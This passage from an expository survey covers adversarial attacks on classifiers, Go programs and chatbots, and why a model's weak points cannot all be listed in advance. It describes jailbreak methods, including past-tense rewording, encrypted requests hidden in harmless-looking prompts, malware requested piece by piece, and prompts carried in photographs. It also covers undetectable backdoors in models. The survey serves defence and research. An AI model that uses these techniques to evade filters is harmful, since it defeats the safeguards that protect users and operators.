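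Other guarantees rely on access to the attacker. Dai and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's set but can query him during training. As a simple example, suppose the bookshop's owner has 1,000 candidate filters and knows that one of them never makes a mistake. She follows their majority vote. Whenever an attack gets past the vote, at least half the remaining filters were wrong about it, and she discards those. After at most nine successful attacks, only the perfect filter is left. She doesn't have to describe any attack in advance, but the method works only if she recognises each successful attack and has a perfect filter on her list.

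Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) studied an intermediate case, in which the defender knows a collection of possible perturbation sets, one of which is the attacker's. She can then learn in some cases where she couldn't if she knew nothing about the attacker's set, but their main positive result still assumes she can query a perfect attacker. Neither condition holds when an attacker first appears after the system's release and keeps his successful attacks secret.

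### Learning a new attack without forgetting the old one

A developer who learns of a new attack can then train the system on it. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained a classifier on L2 attacks, then gave it three short rounds of extra training, each on one new attack: a warp, then L∞ changes, then a shift of colours. The table shows its accuracy after each stage. "Worst of the four" counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all four attacks on it.

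| Latest training | L2 | Warp | L∞ | Colour shift | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Warp | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| L∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Colour shift | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

The warp fooled the original classifier on almost every image, yet less than three hours of training on warped images raised its accuracy on them to 54.5%. So the classifier had failed because S left the warp out, not because warped images are too hard to recognise. But the training also lowered its accuracy against L2 attacks by 24 points, and the next round of training undid most of the improvement on warps. By the end, an attacker who could pick any of the four attacks did nearly as well as at the start.

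Dai and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective:

λ · (average over images of max_{x′∈C(x)} ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂)

Here h(x) is the classifier's list of raw scores for the ten classes, C(x) contains the versions of x that the known attack can produce, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the scores from changing under attack, even when the predicted label stays correct. They justify the penalty with a bound similar to the one on variation, but this bound doesn't require either attack's set to contain the other's. It also includes a term for the unforeseen attack, and the defender can't measure that term.

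When the first classifier was trained with this penalty, still using only L2 attacks, its accuracy against the warp rose from 2.1% to 48.2%, an unusually large gain for an attack not used in training. Its accuracy against the worst of the four attacks rose from 1.2% to 31.3%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two percentage points, but training took twice as long.

The gain from the penalty shrinks when the attacker has more attacks to choose from. In a further test on twelve attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA, a somewhat weaker penalty raised accuracy against the worst of the twelve from 0.1% to 5.9%. The best penalty in that test reached 8.4%. On average, the same classifiers withstood individual attacks about half the time.

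The penalty matters less once the developer has seen all the attacks. Training without it on every known attack in each round, using whichever did the most damage to each image, gave 36.0% accuracy against the worst of the four. The penalised version, which trained on one attack per batch, reached 34.9% in almost the same total training time. Training from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.4% but took more than twice as long.

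### Go programs that lose to variations on an old trick

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it, and it is far better than any human. It learned mostly by playing against itself, which might seem like the most thorough kind of adversarial training, since its opponent improved whenever it did.

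Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After training that used 0.13% of KataGo's training budget, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead).

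The researchers then blocked this weak point with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result. They repeated the attack, and the new attacker found another weakness. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. A person would capture the small group inside first.

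How well this cyclic attack works depends on how many positions, or "visits", KataGo examines per move. By a later estimate, 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% against the original at ten million. Yet the same attacker loses to human amateurs, and beats KataGo only because KataGo misplays positions of this kind.

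Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, asked whether anyone could repair the weakness. Go should be a favourable case for the defender. The attacker can only make legal moves, the program plays far better than people do, and human novices can learn the remedy in minutes. The study tested three defences:

- *Example positions.* KataGo's developer began some of its practice games from positions that contained the ring. As *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains, these came from games against the attacker and from other cyclic positions that online players had identified. They started at 0.08% of practice games and grew to a few tenths of a percent.
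- *Repeated rounds.* The researchers trained KataGo against the attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and went through nine such rounds.
- *A different network.* They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

All three defences did well against the original cyclic attacker, which never beat the version trained on example positions. The version from the repeated rounds lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. The transformer lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits, although nobody had trained it against the attack.

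The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defended program | New attack | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Example positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
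| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Repeated rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack is fully unforeseen. In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a line of play that relies on taking one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture.

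The other results are more troubling, because the cyclic attack was already known. By December 2023 KataGo had trained on such positions for a year. The new attackers made the ring longer, or changed the stones inside it, and won again. A person would see these as the same trick with the same remedy. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the network learned about one variation doesn't carry over smoothly to the next. So a defender who trains a system against what people would call one kind of attack may protect it only against variations like those in her examples.

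In each round of training, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in over 95% of games at 256 visits and kept its defences against earlier ones, but the next attacker usually found another variation. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so the researchers think faster ways to generate varied attacks might eventually close the gap. The training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games, where the original version beat the hardened one 66% of the time at 4,096 visits.

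The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and more training didn't help it. The new attackers also needed a lot of computing. The one that beat the May 2024 program took about 3,700 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics card, counting the earlier attackers it started from. Few people would use that much computing to win at Go, but once an attacker program has found an attack, others can use it without the computers. A human expert reproduced several of these attacks by hand.

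The transformer's result is weaker evidence of how much compute an attack needs, since that program had far less training than KataGo. Most of the 467% went into training the original attacker, and adapting it took about 410 of those days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. The researchers built the transformer to find the cause of the weakness. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn to judge whether stones are safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. The transformer had the same weakness, so the researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent that exploits its blind spot, because the opponent has the same one.

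### Language models trained to refuse

Developers train chatbots to refuse by showing them harmful requests with suitable refusals. Here S consists of the ways those requests are worded. In 2024 Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many leading models would answer a request they normally refused if it was reworded to ask how people did the thing in the past. With GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, the success rate was 1% for direct requests and 88% when the attacker could try 20 past-tense versions of each. Some of that increase may be due to the number of attempts. But any reader would see through the change of tense, much as any Go player would see through a longer ring. Adding past-tense examples to the training data largely fixed the problem, as training on warped images had done for the image classifier.

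Latent adversarial training tries to avoid choosing the wording at all. Casper and colleagues proposed it as a defence against unforeseen failures in 2024. The trainer lets the attack alter the model's internal activity instead of its input:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} ℓ(g_θ(h_θ(x) + δ), y) ]

Here h_θ is the part of the model up to some chosen layer, g_θ is the rest, and δ is a change to the numbers that pass between them. Many different prompts may lead a model into a similar internal state. If so, training it to behave well in that state protects it against all of them, including prompts that nobody has written. Searching for δ is also much easier than searching over text, because the internal numbers can change by small amounts and tokens can't. Similarly, Tseng and colleagues suggest using the method for Go programs to spend less time finding attacks.

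The trainer still has to choose a layer and a limit ε on the size of δ, and these choices play the same role as S. An attack falls outside her training if it moves the model's internal state further than ε or in a way that shows up only in later layers. Some of the changes she trains on may correspond to no possible prompt, which would waste part of the effort. Casper and colleagues reported that the method usually gave more protection against held-out attacks than training on altered inputs, and better performance on ordinary inputs. But they compared it with a weak alternative and didn't test it against attackers who adapt. Circuit Breakers, which also trains a model's internal activity, had looked strong against fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues broke it.

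## Why a model's weak points cannot all be listed in advance

Training a model on attacks protects it best against the attacks its developer chose. If she could list every weak point before release, she could train on the whole list, and no attack would be unforeseen. She faces four obstacles. There are too many possible inputs to test, and image classifiers have errors close to almost every input. Some harmful inputs are computationally hard to tell from harmless ones, and the system changes after she finishes the list. Some of these obstacles are much stronger evidence than others that a complete list is impossible.

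### More inputs than anyone can test

A string of 20 tokens is roughly one sentence, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, such strings. OpenAI spent 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks. If it had used those hours to test these strings, at 1,000 a second on each GPU, it would have covered about 2.5 trillion of them, or one in every 4 × 10⁸⁷.

Most of these strings are gibberish, so the count exaggerates the problem. But even if a writer had only ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10²⁰ strings, 40 million times as many as the same effort would cover. Each further sentence in the conversation multiplies the number by 10²⁰.

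Weak points can also be both rare and numerous. If there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings and one in 10⁵⁰ is a weak point, there are 10⁵⁰ weak points, yet 2.5 trillion random tests would almost certainly find none. An attacker who follows a gradient or learns from each reply doesn't have to rely on random guesses.

There are too many possible inputs for anyone to check one at a time, but that doesn't prove that weak points exist or that a developer can't check all the inputs together. A program that adds two 50-digit numbers also has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and a short proof can show that it is right on all of them. Such a proof needs an exact definition of a right answer and a program simple enough to reason about, and the developer of a chatbot has neither. She can test a sample to estimate how many weak points remain, but she can't use the estimate to find them.

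### Errors close to almost every image

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere it is on. They trained a small network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But when they searched for errors by moving along the inner sphere from random starting points, they found them at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

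They also proved a limit that holds for every classifier, whatever its design. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. For p = 99% and n = 500, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Doubling this limit requires cutting the classifier's error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

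Almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. The best way to keep a model's errors far from other points is to gather them in a cap around one pole. But a cap covering even 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, so it is close to almost every point on the sphere.

The theorem doesn't rule out a classifier with no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network better suited to the task on an unlimited supply of points, and it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. When they trained the same network on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but a search could still find points it misclassified.

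Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made a similar argument for photographs. Suppose that random noise changes each of an image's n numbers with standard deviation s, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part has standard deviation s however large n is. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

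d = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

If a classifier gets 0.1% of an image's noisy copies wrong, the distance d from the original to the nearest error is 3.1s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each of the image's n numbers. A typical noisy copy is much farther away, at about s√n, because the noise in every number adds to the distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so that distance is about 388s. The classifier therefore has an error about 125 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is, even though it classifies 99.9% of the noisy copies correctly.

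Real boundaries aren't flat, but the formula came close for most of the images Ford and colleagues tested. In one case, a classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The noise had s = 0.08 and a length of about 31. The formula gives a distance of 0.25 from the photograph to the nearest image labelled "poodle", and a search found one at 0.19. When the search accepted any wrong label, it found an error at 0.02.

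The sphere is an artificial case, and Ford's formula starts from an error rate that someone has measured. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, instead looked for a limit that depends on the images themselves. They scaled each number in an image to lie between 0 and 1, and considered any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within distance ε of an error, with probability at least

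1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how tightly the class is concentrated, and equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over all possible images. In that case, 99.97% of its images are misclassified or within a distance of 1 from a misclassified image. For comparison, opposite corners of the space are 388 apart if n is 150,528.

However, images drawn evenly from all possible ones look like television static. Suppose instead that each number in a class of photographs varies over only half its range. U is then 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 129. A change that large shifts a typical number by a third of the full brightness range, which anyone would notice. Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

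Together, these results show that a classifier with a small error rate can have errors near almost every image, so a list of its errors would have to be about as long as a list of images. The results don't rule out removing the errors through better training, and they don't apply directly to chatbots, because they involve small changes in numbers rather than changes of wording.

### Messages that a filter can't judge

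*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably recognise attacks on unlisted weak points as they arrive if it has to judge text by its meaning. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. A filter for a chatbot that reads and writes code faces the same problem. But Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because real computers have limited memory and real messages have limited length.

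Their other argument does cover messages of limited length. Suppose the bookshop's customer teaches the chatbot a code in which "The library closes at nine" means "The butler did it". The chatbot can then give away the ending in a reply that looks harmless. For any permitted reply, some code turns a forbidden reply into it. If the filter must block every reply from which the user might recover something forbidden, and the user's codes are unknown, it has to block everything or nothing.

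This standard is extreme, since the filter must block a reply for anything it could mean. The argument also depends on the model being able to apply any code without mistakes. And the customer has to explain the code, so a filter that reads the whole conversation may catch the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues answer that the explanation can itself be a program, and the filter may have to run it to determine its effect.

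A user can also get a forbidden answer by asking for it in parts that are each allowed. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a user who requests malware one function at a time, in separate conversations, where each function is harmless alone. A filter that checks one conversation at a time could not check the whole program. But the user has to know how the parts fit together, so this method helps skilled attackers most.

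Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a more precise limit on filters that are much cheaper to run than the model they protect. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but takes a long, predictable amount of computation to solve. One standard puzzle is to start with a number r and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

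r^(2ᵗ) mod n

The person who sets the puzzle chooses n as the product of two secret primes, and knowing them gives the setter a shortcut. Take n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, there is no known way for someone without them to avoid doing all t squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

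The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary-looking text. To do this, the attacker has a language model write a harmless prompt. The model normally uses random numbers to help choose each word, but the attacker replaces those numbers with the hidden message. The target model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

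Ball and colleagues prove related results for other settings. In the table, an efficient filter is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

| What the filter checks | Setting | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Attacker and model share no secret | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | Attacker and model share a secret key | All efficient filters | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
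| Prompts | The model has a public key, which the filter also knows | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption exists |
| Answers | Neither model nor filter can measure the harm directly | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |

Most cryptographers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. A bigger limitation is that each theorem shows only that the filters fail for some model. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, since they designed it to decode hidden messages. Their proof refutes any claim that a filter that uses little compute will work for every model. It doesn't settle whether such a filter works for a particular chatbot, and it doesn't cover probes that read the model's internal activity.

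Experiments on real filters add only weak support. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, put filters with limited budgets around current language models. As they raised the budgets, the rate of harmful output fell and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by keywords, so some of the output still counted as harmful may have been harmless text containing those keywords.

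### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Someone who has a model's weights might try to find its weak points by examining them instead of sending the model inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can fail if the person who trained the model is dishonest. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

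If the bank can only send inputs and see the results, the company can do this to any classifier. It adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of the secret key can produce. The classifier behaves normally unless one part of the application is a valid signature for the rest. If one-way functions exist, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. However, an expert who examined the network itself might notice the signature check.

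Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction for the case where the bank has all the weights and the training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer and a random first set of weights. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly, but chooses "random" weights that contain a hidden pattern. To tell these from truly random weights, the bank would have to solve a problem that some modern encryption relies on being hard.

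This is a problem for anyone who certifies models. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test based on queries alone could distinguish it from a robust one. The proof is much narrower when an inspector can see the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it doesn't extend to pre-trained models, whose weights follow no known random distribution.

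Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also object that, in the construction based on encryption problems, an outsider can find stronger adversarial examples without the key than the company can with it. They build a backdoor for deep networks that even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have little chance of detecting. It requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much. Someone with the key can produce pairs of very different inputs that get almost the same output, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

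Some saboteurs can tamper only with the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of training examples can't be hidden in this way. If those examples taught the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training to get a detector, but a defender who suspects nothing has no such examples.

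These results mean that a buyer can't rely on inspection to rule out weak points in a stranger's model. They apply much less to a developer who trained the model herself, because nobody has deliberately hidden its flaws from her.

### Systems that change after the list is made

A list of weak points describes one system at one time. Suppose a bookshop owner made her list when her chatbot read only typed messages, and she now lets it read photographs of receipts. An attacker can put instructions in a photograph, which her list doesn't cover. Each new tool also adds combinations that an attacker might use. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more.

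A new tool can also make an old attack work better. Glukhov and colleagues note that language models often make mistakes when they apply a complicated cipher, but that a model with a code interpreter may apply it perfectly. A developer who had dismissed cipher-based attacks as impractical would have to test them again.

Fixing a weak point changes the model, and training against a new attack can make a model more vulnerable to an old one, as happened with Dai and colleagues' image classifier. So once a developer has fixed every weak point on a list, the list may no longer apply to the model.

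Changes to a system are a reason to keep updating the list of its weak points, but a change doesn't necessarily add new ones. A newer model may resist more attacks than the old one, and removing a tool closes every attack route that depended on it. An owner who never changed her system would avoid the problem of changing weak points, but she would still have more inputs than she could test.

### Whether the theorems describe real systems

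A sceptic can object that a theorem about the worst possible model may not apply to the models people build. This objection is strong against the results on filters and backdoors, which rely on models deliberately designed to misbehave. It also applies to Shafahi's formula if real photographs are concentrated enough.

Some experiments support the reply. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an image task where they knew which images could occur naturally. When they allowed only those images as attacks, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the remaining errors were on images that a person would also find difficult. But attackers don't have to use natural images. Gilmer and colleagues also found errors on the sphere itself, where all the natural inputs lay.

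Gilmer and colleagues also checked their result against real handwritten digits. An ordinary network misread 0.7% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to an error was 1.3. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away on average. Geometry alone would therefore allow a classifier about as accurate as theirs to be roughly five times as robust, so the network's weakness must come largely from its training or design.

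The reply is weaker against Ford and colleagues, because their formula fits ordinary classifiers that nobody had tampered with, and it doesn't address the number of possible inputs. Ball and colleagues add that contrived flaws sometimes turn out to be real. In 2016, thieves took over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw that experts had considered theoretical. One case is little evidence of how often this happens. Still, the sceptic has shown only that a complete list may be possible for some systems. A developer would also need a way to make the list and to know that it was complete.

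### Blocking only the harms that matter

Another reply is that a defender doesn't need the whole list, because most errors do no damage. If the bookshop's software can't issue a refund without the owner's approval, she doesn't need to know which of 10¹⁰⁰ messages would have led the chatbot to issue one. Ball and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that an output filter is trivial to build where harmful answers are easy to recognize. The reply succeeds almost completely for harms that require one checkable action.

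Filtering works only partly when the harm lies in what a chatbot tells someone. If it must keep a murderer's identity secret, the owner can block every reply that contains his name, but the chatbot might still give his initials or rule out the other suspects one by one. Filtering fails when nobody can easily judge the harm. Ball and colleagues imagine a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. A filter would have to identify the plan's effects better than most of its readers could.

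The owner also has to think of the harm in advance. A list of harms is much shorter than a list of messages, but it can still have gaps. A filter that stops the chatbot from revealing the endings of novels won't stop it from giving one customer's address to another.

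## Estimating the weak points that testing has missed

A developer who can't list every weak point can still estimate how much her testing has missed. She can base the estimate on how many attacks failed, how often the successful ones repeated each other, and how close the failed ones came to succeeding.

### When every attack fails

Suppose testers send a chatbot 1,500 independent attacks and none succeeds. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 1,500 fail is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 0.2%, and lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 0.2% the 95% upper bound on p. After n failures and no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n.

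A bound of 0.2% is weak assurance against an attacker who can try many times. If p were 0.2%, another 1,500 attacks of the same kind would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million failed attacks in a row.

The calculation also goes wrong if the attacks aren't independent. Suppose the 1,500 attacks are 30 ideas, each reworded 50 times, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers have then, in effect, tried only 30 attacks, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

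### Techniques that turn up only once

Suppose instead that 200 attacks succeed. The testers sort them by technique and find 40 techniques that appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next success will use a new technique at

f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of techniques seen once and n is the number of successes. Here it is 40/200, or 20%. To see why, pick one of the 200 successes at random and pretend that it hasn't happened yet. Compared with the other 199, its technique is new only if it is one of the 40.

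*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to make it crash. The methods come from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. Each input is treated as an animal, and the path it takes through the software's code as its species. The table shows two moments in a week-long test of a program that decodes images.

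| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 78% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 98% |

The last column uses Chao1, another formula from ecology, which estimates the number of unseen species as roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice, so the formula gave about 1,430 unseen paths, for a total of nearly 6,400. After a day the estimated total was about 5,200. The first estimate was too high and the second too low, since by the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and Böhme's estimate of the total was 5,408.

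*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that when a fuzzer has caused no crashes, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because an error would count as a new species.

The estimate depends on how testers sort jailbreaks into techniques, because a jailbreak technique, unlike a path through a program, has no exact definition. Testers might count the butler, the detective and the ghost as three techniques that each appear once, or as one technique, role-play, that appears several times. In the example above, coarser sorting might reduce the number of techniques seen only once from 40 to four, which would lower the estimate from 20% to 2% with no change in the chatbot. A developer can still compare two rounds of testing if she sorts both in the same way. The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm a new technique would do.

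### The rising cost of each further find

Böhme's fuzzer found almost as many paths in its first day as in the whole week. Böhme and Falk (2020) measured this slowdown on almost 300 programs in *Fuzzing*. Doubling the number of machines halves the time it takes to find the same bugs again. But finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor, perhaps two.

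Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million for a month, finds five serious bugs and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker who ran the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines would find at most five more. They extrapolated to larger numbers of machines, rather than running them, by rescaling the times in their records on the assumption that twice the machines do the same work in half the time.

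This rule favours a defender who tests heavily, as long as the attacker uses the same fuzzer. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the security researcher Ross Anderson notes that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, but show several bugs as soon as a second person tries. The second tester looks in different places, where the bugs that are easy to find still remain.

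### What two teams find in common

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch has marks. Testers can do the same with two teams that work separately. Suppose one team finds 30 weak points, the other finds 25, and five are on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's 30, or one in six. If it found one in six of all weak points, its 25 imply a total of

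30 × 25 / 5 = 150

The teams found 50 different weak points between them, which leaves about 100 of the estimated 150 still to be found. The estimate depends on a small overlap, so chance affects it a lot. If the teams had found three weak points in common, the estimated total would be 250, and with eight it would be 94.

The estimate can be much too low if both teams are more likely to find the easy weak points. Suppose the system has ten easy weak points and 2,000 hard ones. One team finds eight easy and 22 hard ones, and the other finds six easy and 19 hard ones. They should have about five finds in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 150 again, but the true number is 2,010. The estimate will be too high if one team specialises in role-play and the other in ciphers, because their finds will overlap little even if few weak points remain.

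Both teams also have to test the same system. With ordinary software, outside researchers test the released version while Microsoft's own engineers work on the next, so Microsoft suggests counting only the bugs in code that the two versions share. Further training can change every weight in a language model, so two versions may have no unchanged part to compare. A developer can instead rerun both teams' attacks on one version, but this misses any weak points that a team would have found only by searching that version.

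### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson calculated how a lone attacker would fare against a far larger testing team. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker, Paddy, can test for 1,000 hours a year. The defender, Brian, has ten million hours a year and must find any bug that Paddy finds before Paddy does.

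With a million such bugs, one appears about every 1,000 hours of testing, so Paddy finds one in a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but that would take 100 million hours of testing. In ten million hours, Brian finds about 10,000 bugs and has a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. The correction strengthens Anderson's argument, because Brian has almost certainly missed Paddy's bug despite doing 10,000 times as much testing.

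Anderson considers three things that might help the defender. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but then Paddy needs just 100 helpers. A single repair might remove many bugs, for example if a new compiler eliminated a common type of programming error. Or designers could make the part of the program that security depends on so small that testers can find all its bugs.

The calculation assumes that all the bugs are equally obscure. The 10,000 bugs Brian finds are only 1% of the total, so removing them leaves the program failing for Paddy almost as often as before. In his paper on open and closed systems, Anderson describes a more usual pattern, in which some bugs appear within minutes and others take years. Testing removes the common ones first, and after t hours the failure rate falls to about K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. If K is 1, then after Brian's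 ten million hours the program fails about once every ten million hours, and Paddy has a 0.01% chance of finding a bug in his 1,000 hours. Whether Paddy almost certainly wins or loses therefore depends on how much the bugs vary in obscurity.

Evidence from ordinary software gives Anderson's pessimistic case some support. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found that vulnerabilities in two programs with long records, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, declined much more slowly than in an earlier study, which had put the average life of a bug at 1.8 years.

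An AI model fits the pessimistic case if each weak point is a separate string of text and fixing one leaves the rest open. Strings computed from a model's weights come close to this case, because so many strings are possible that two searches are unlikely to find the same one. The variations on the cyclic attack that beat KataGo also come close.

The pessimistic case is a poor description of systems where most successful attacks come from a few directions and one repair fixes a whole direction. A large testing team will then probably find what a lone attacker would find, as OpenAI's automated search did with the fake chain of thought. Most chatbots probably have weak points of both kinds, so heavy testing should protect them much better against common tricks than against unusual ones.

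### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

Counts of successful and failed attacks ignore how close each failed attack came to succeeding. A chatbot may decline two requests but have a one-in-a-million chance of answering the first and a one-in-a-hundred chance of answering the second. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast model failures that nobody has yet seen. They call a query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p.

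The method relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. They then assume that among the highest scores, the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries.

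As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and on a straight line it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 should then have p = 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 p = 10⁻¹. A tester who had sent only 1,000 queries, all with tiny probabilities, could therefore forecast that some query among 100,000 would work one time in ten. The Best-of-N scaling law, by contrast, describes the share of requests that succeed as attempts increase.

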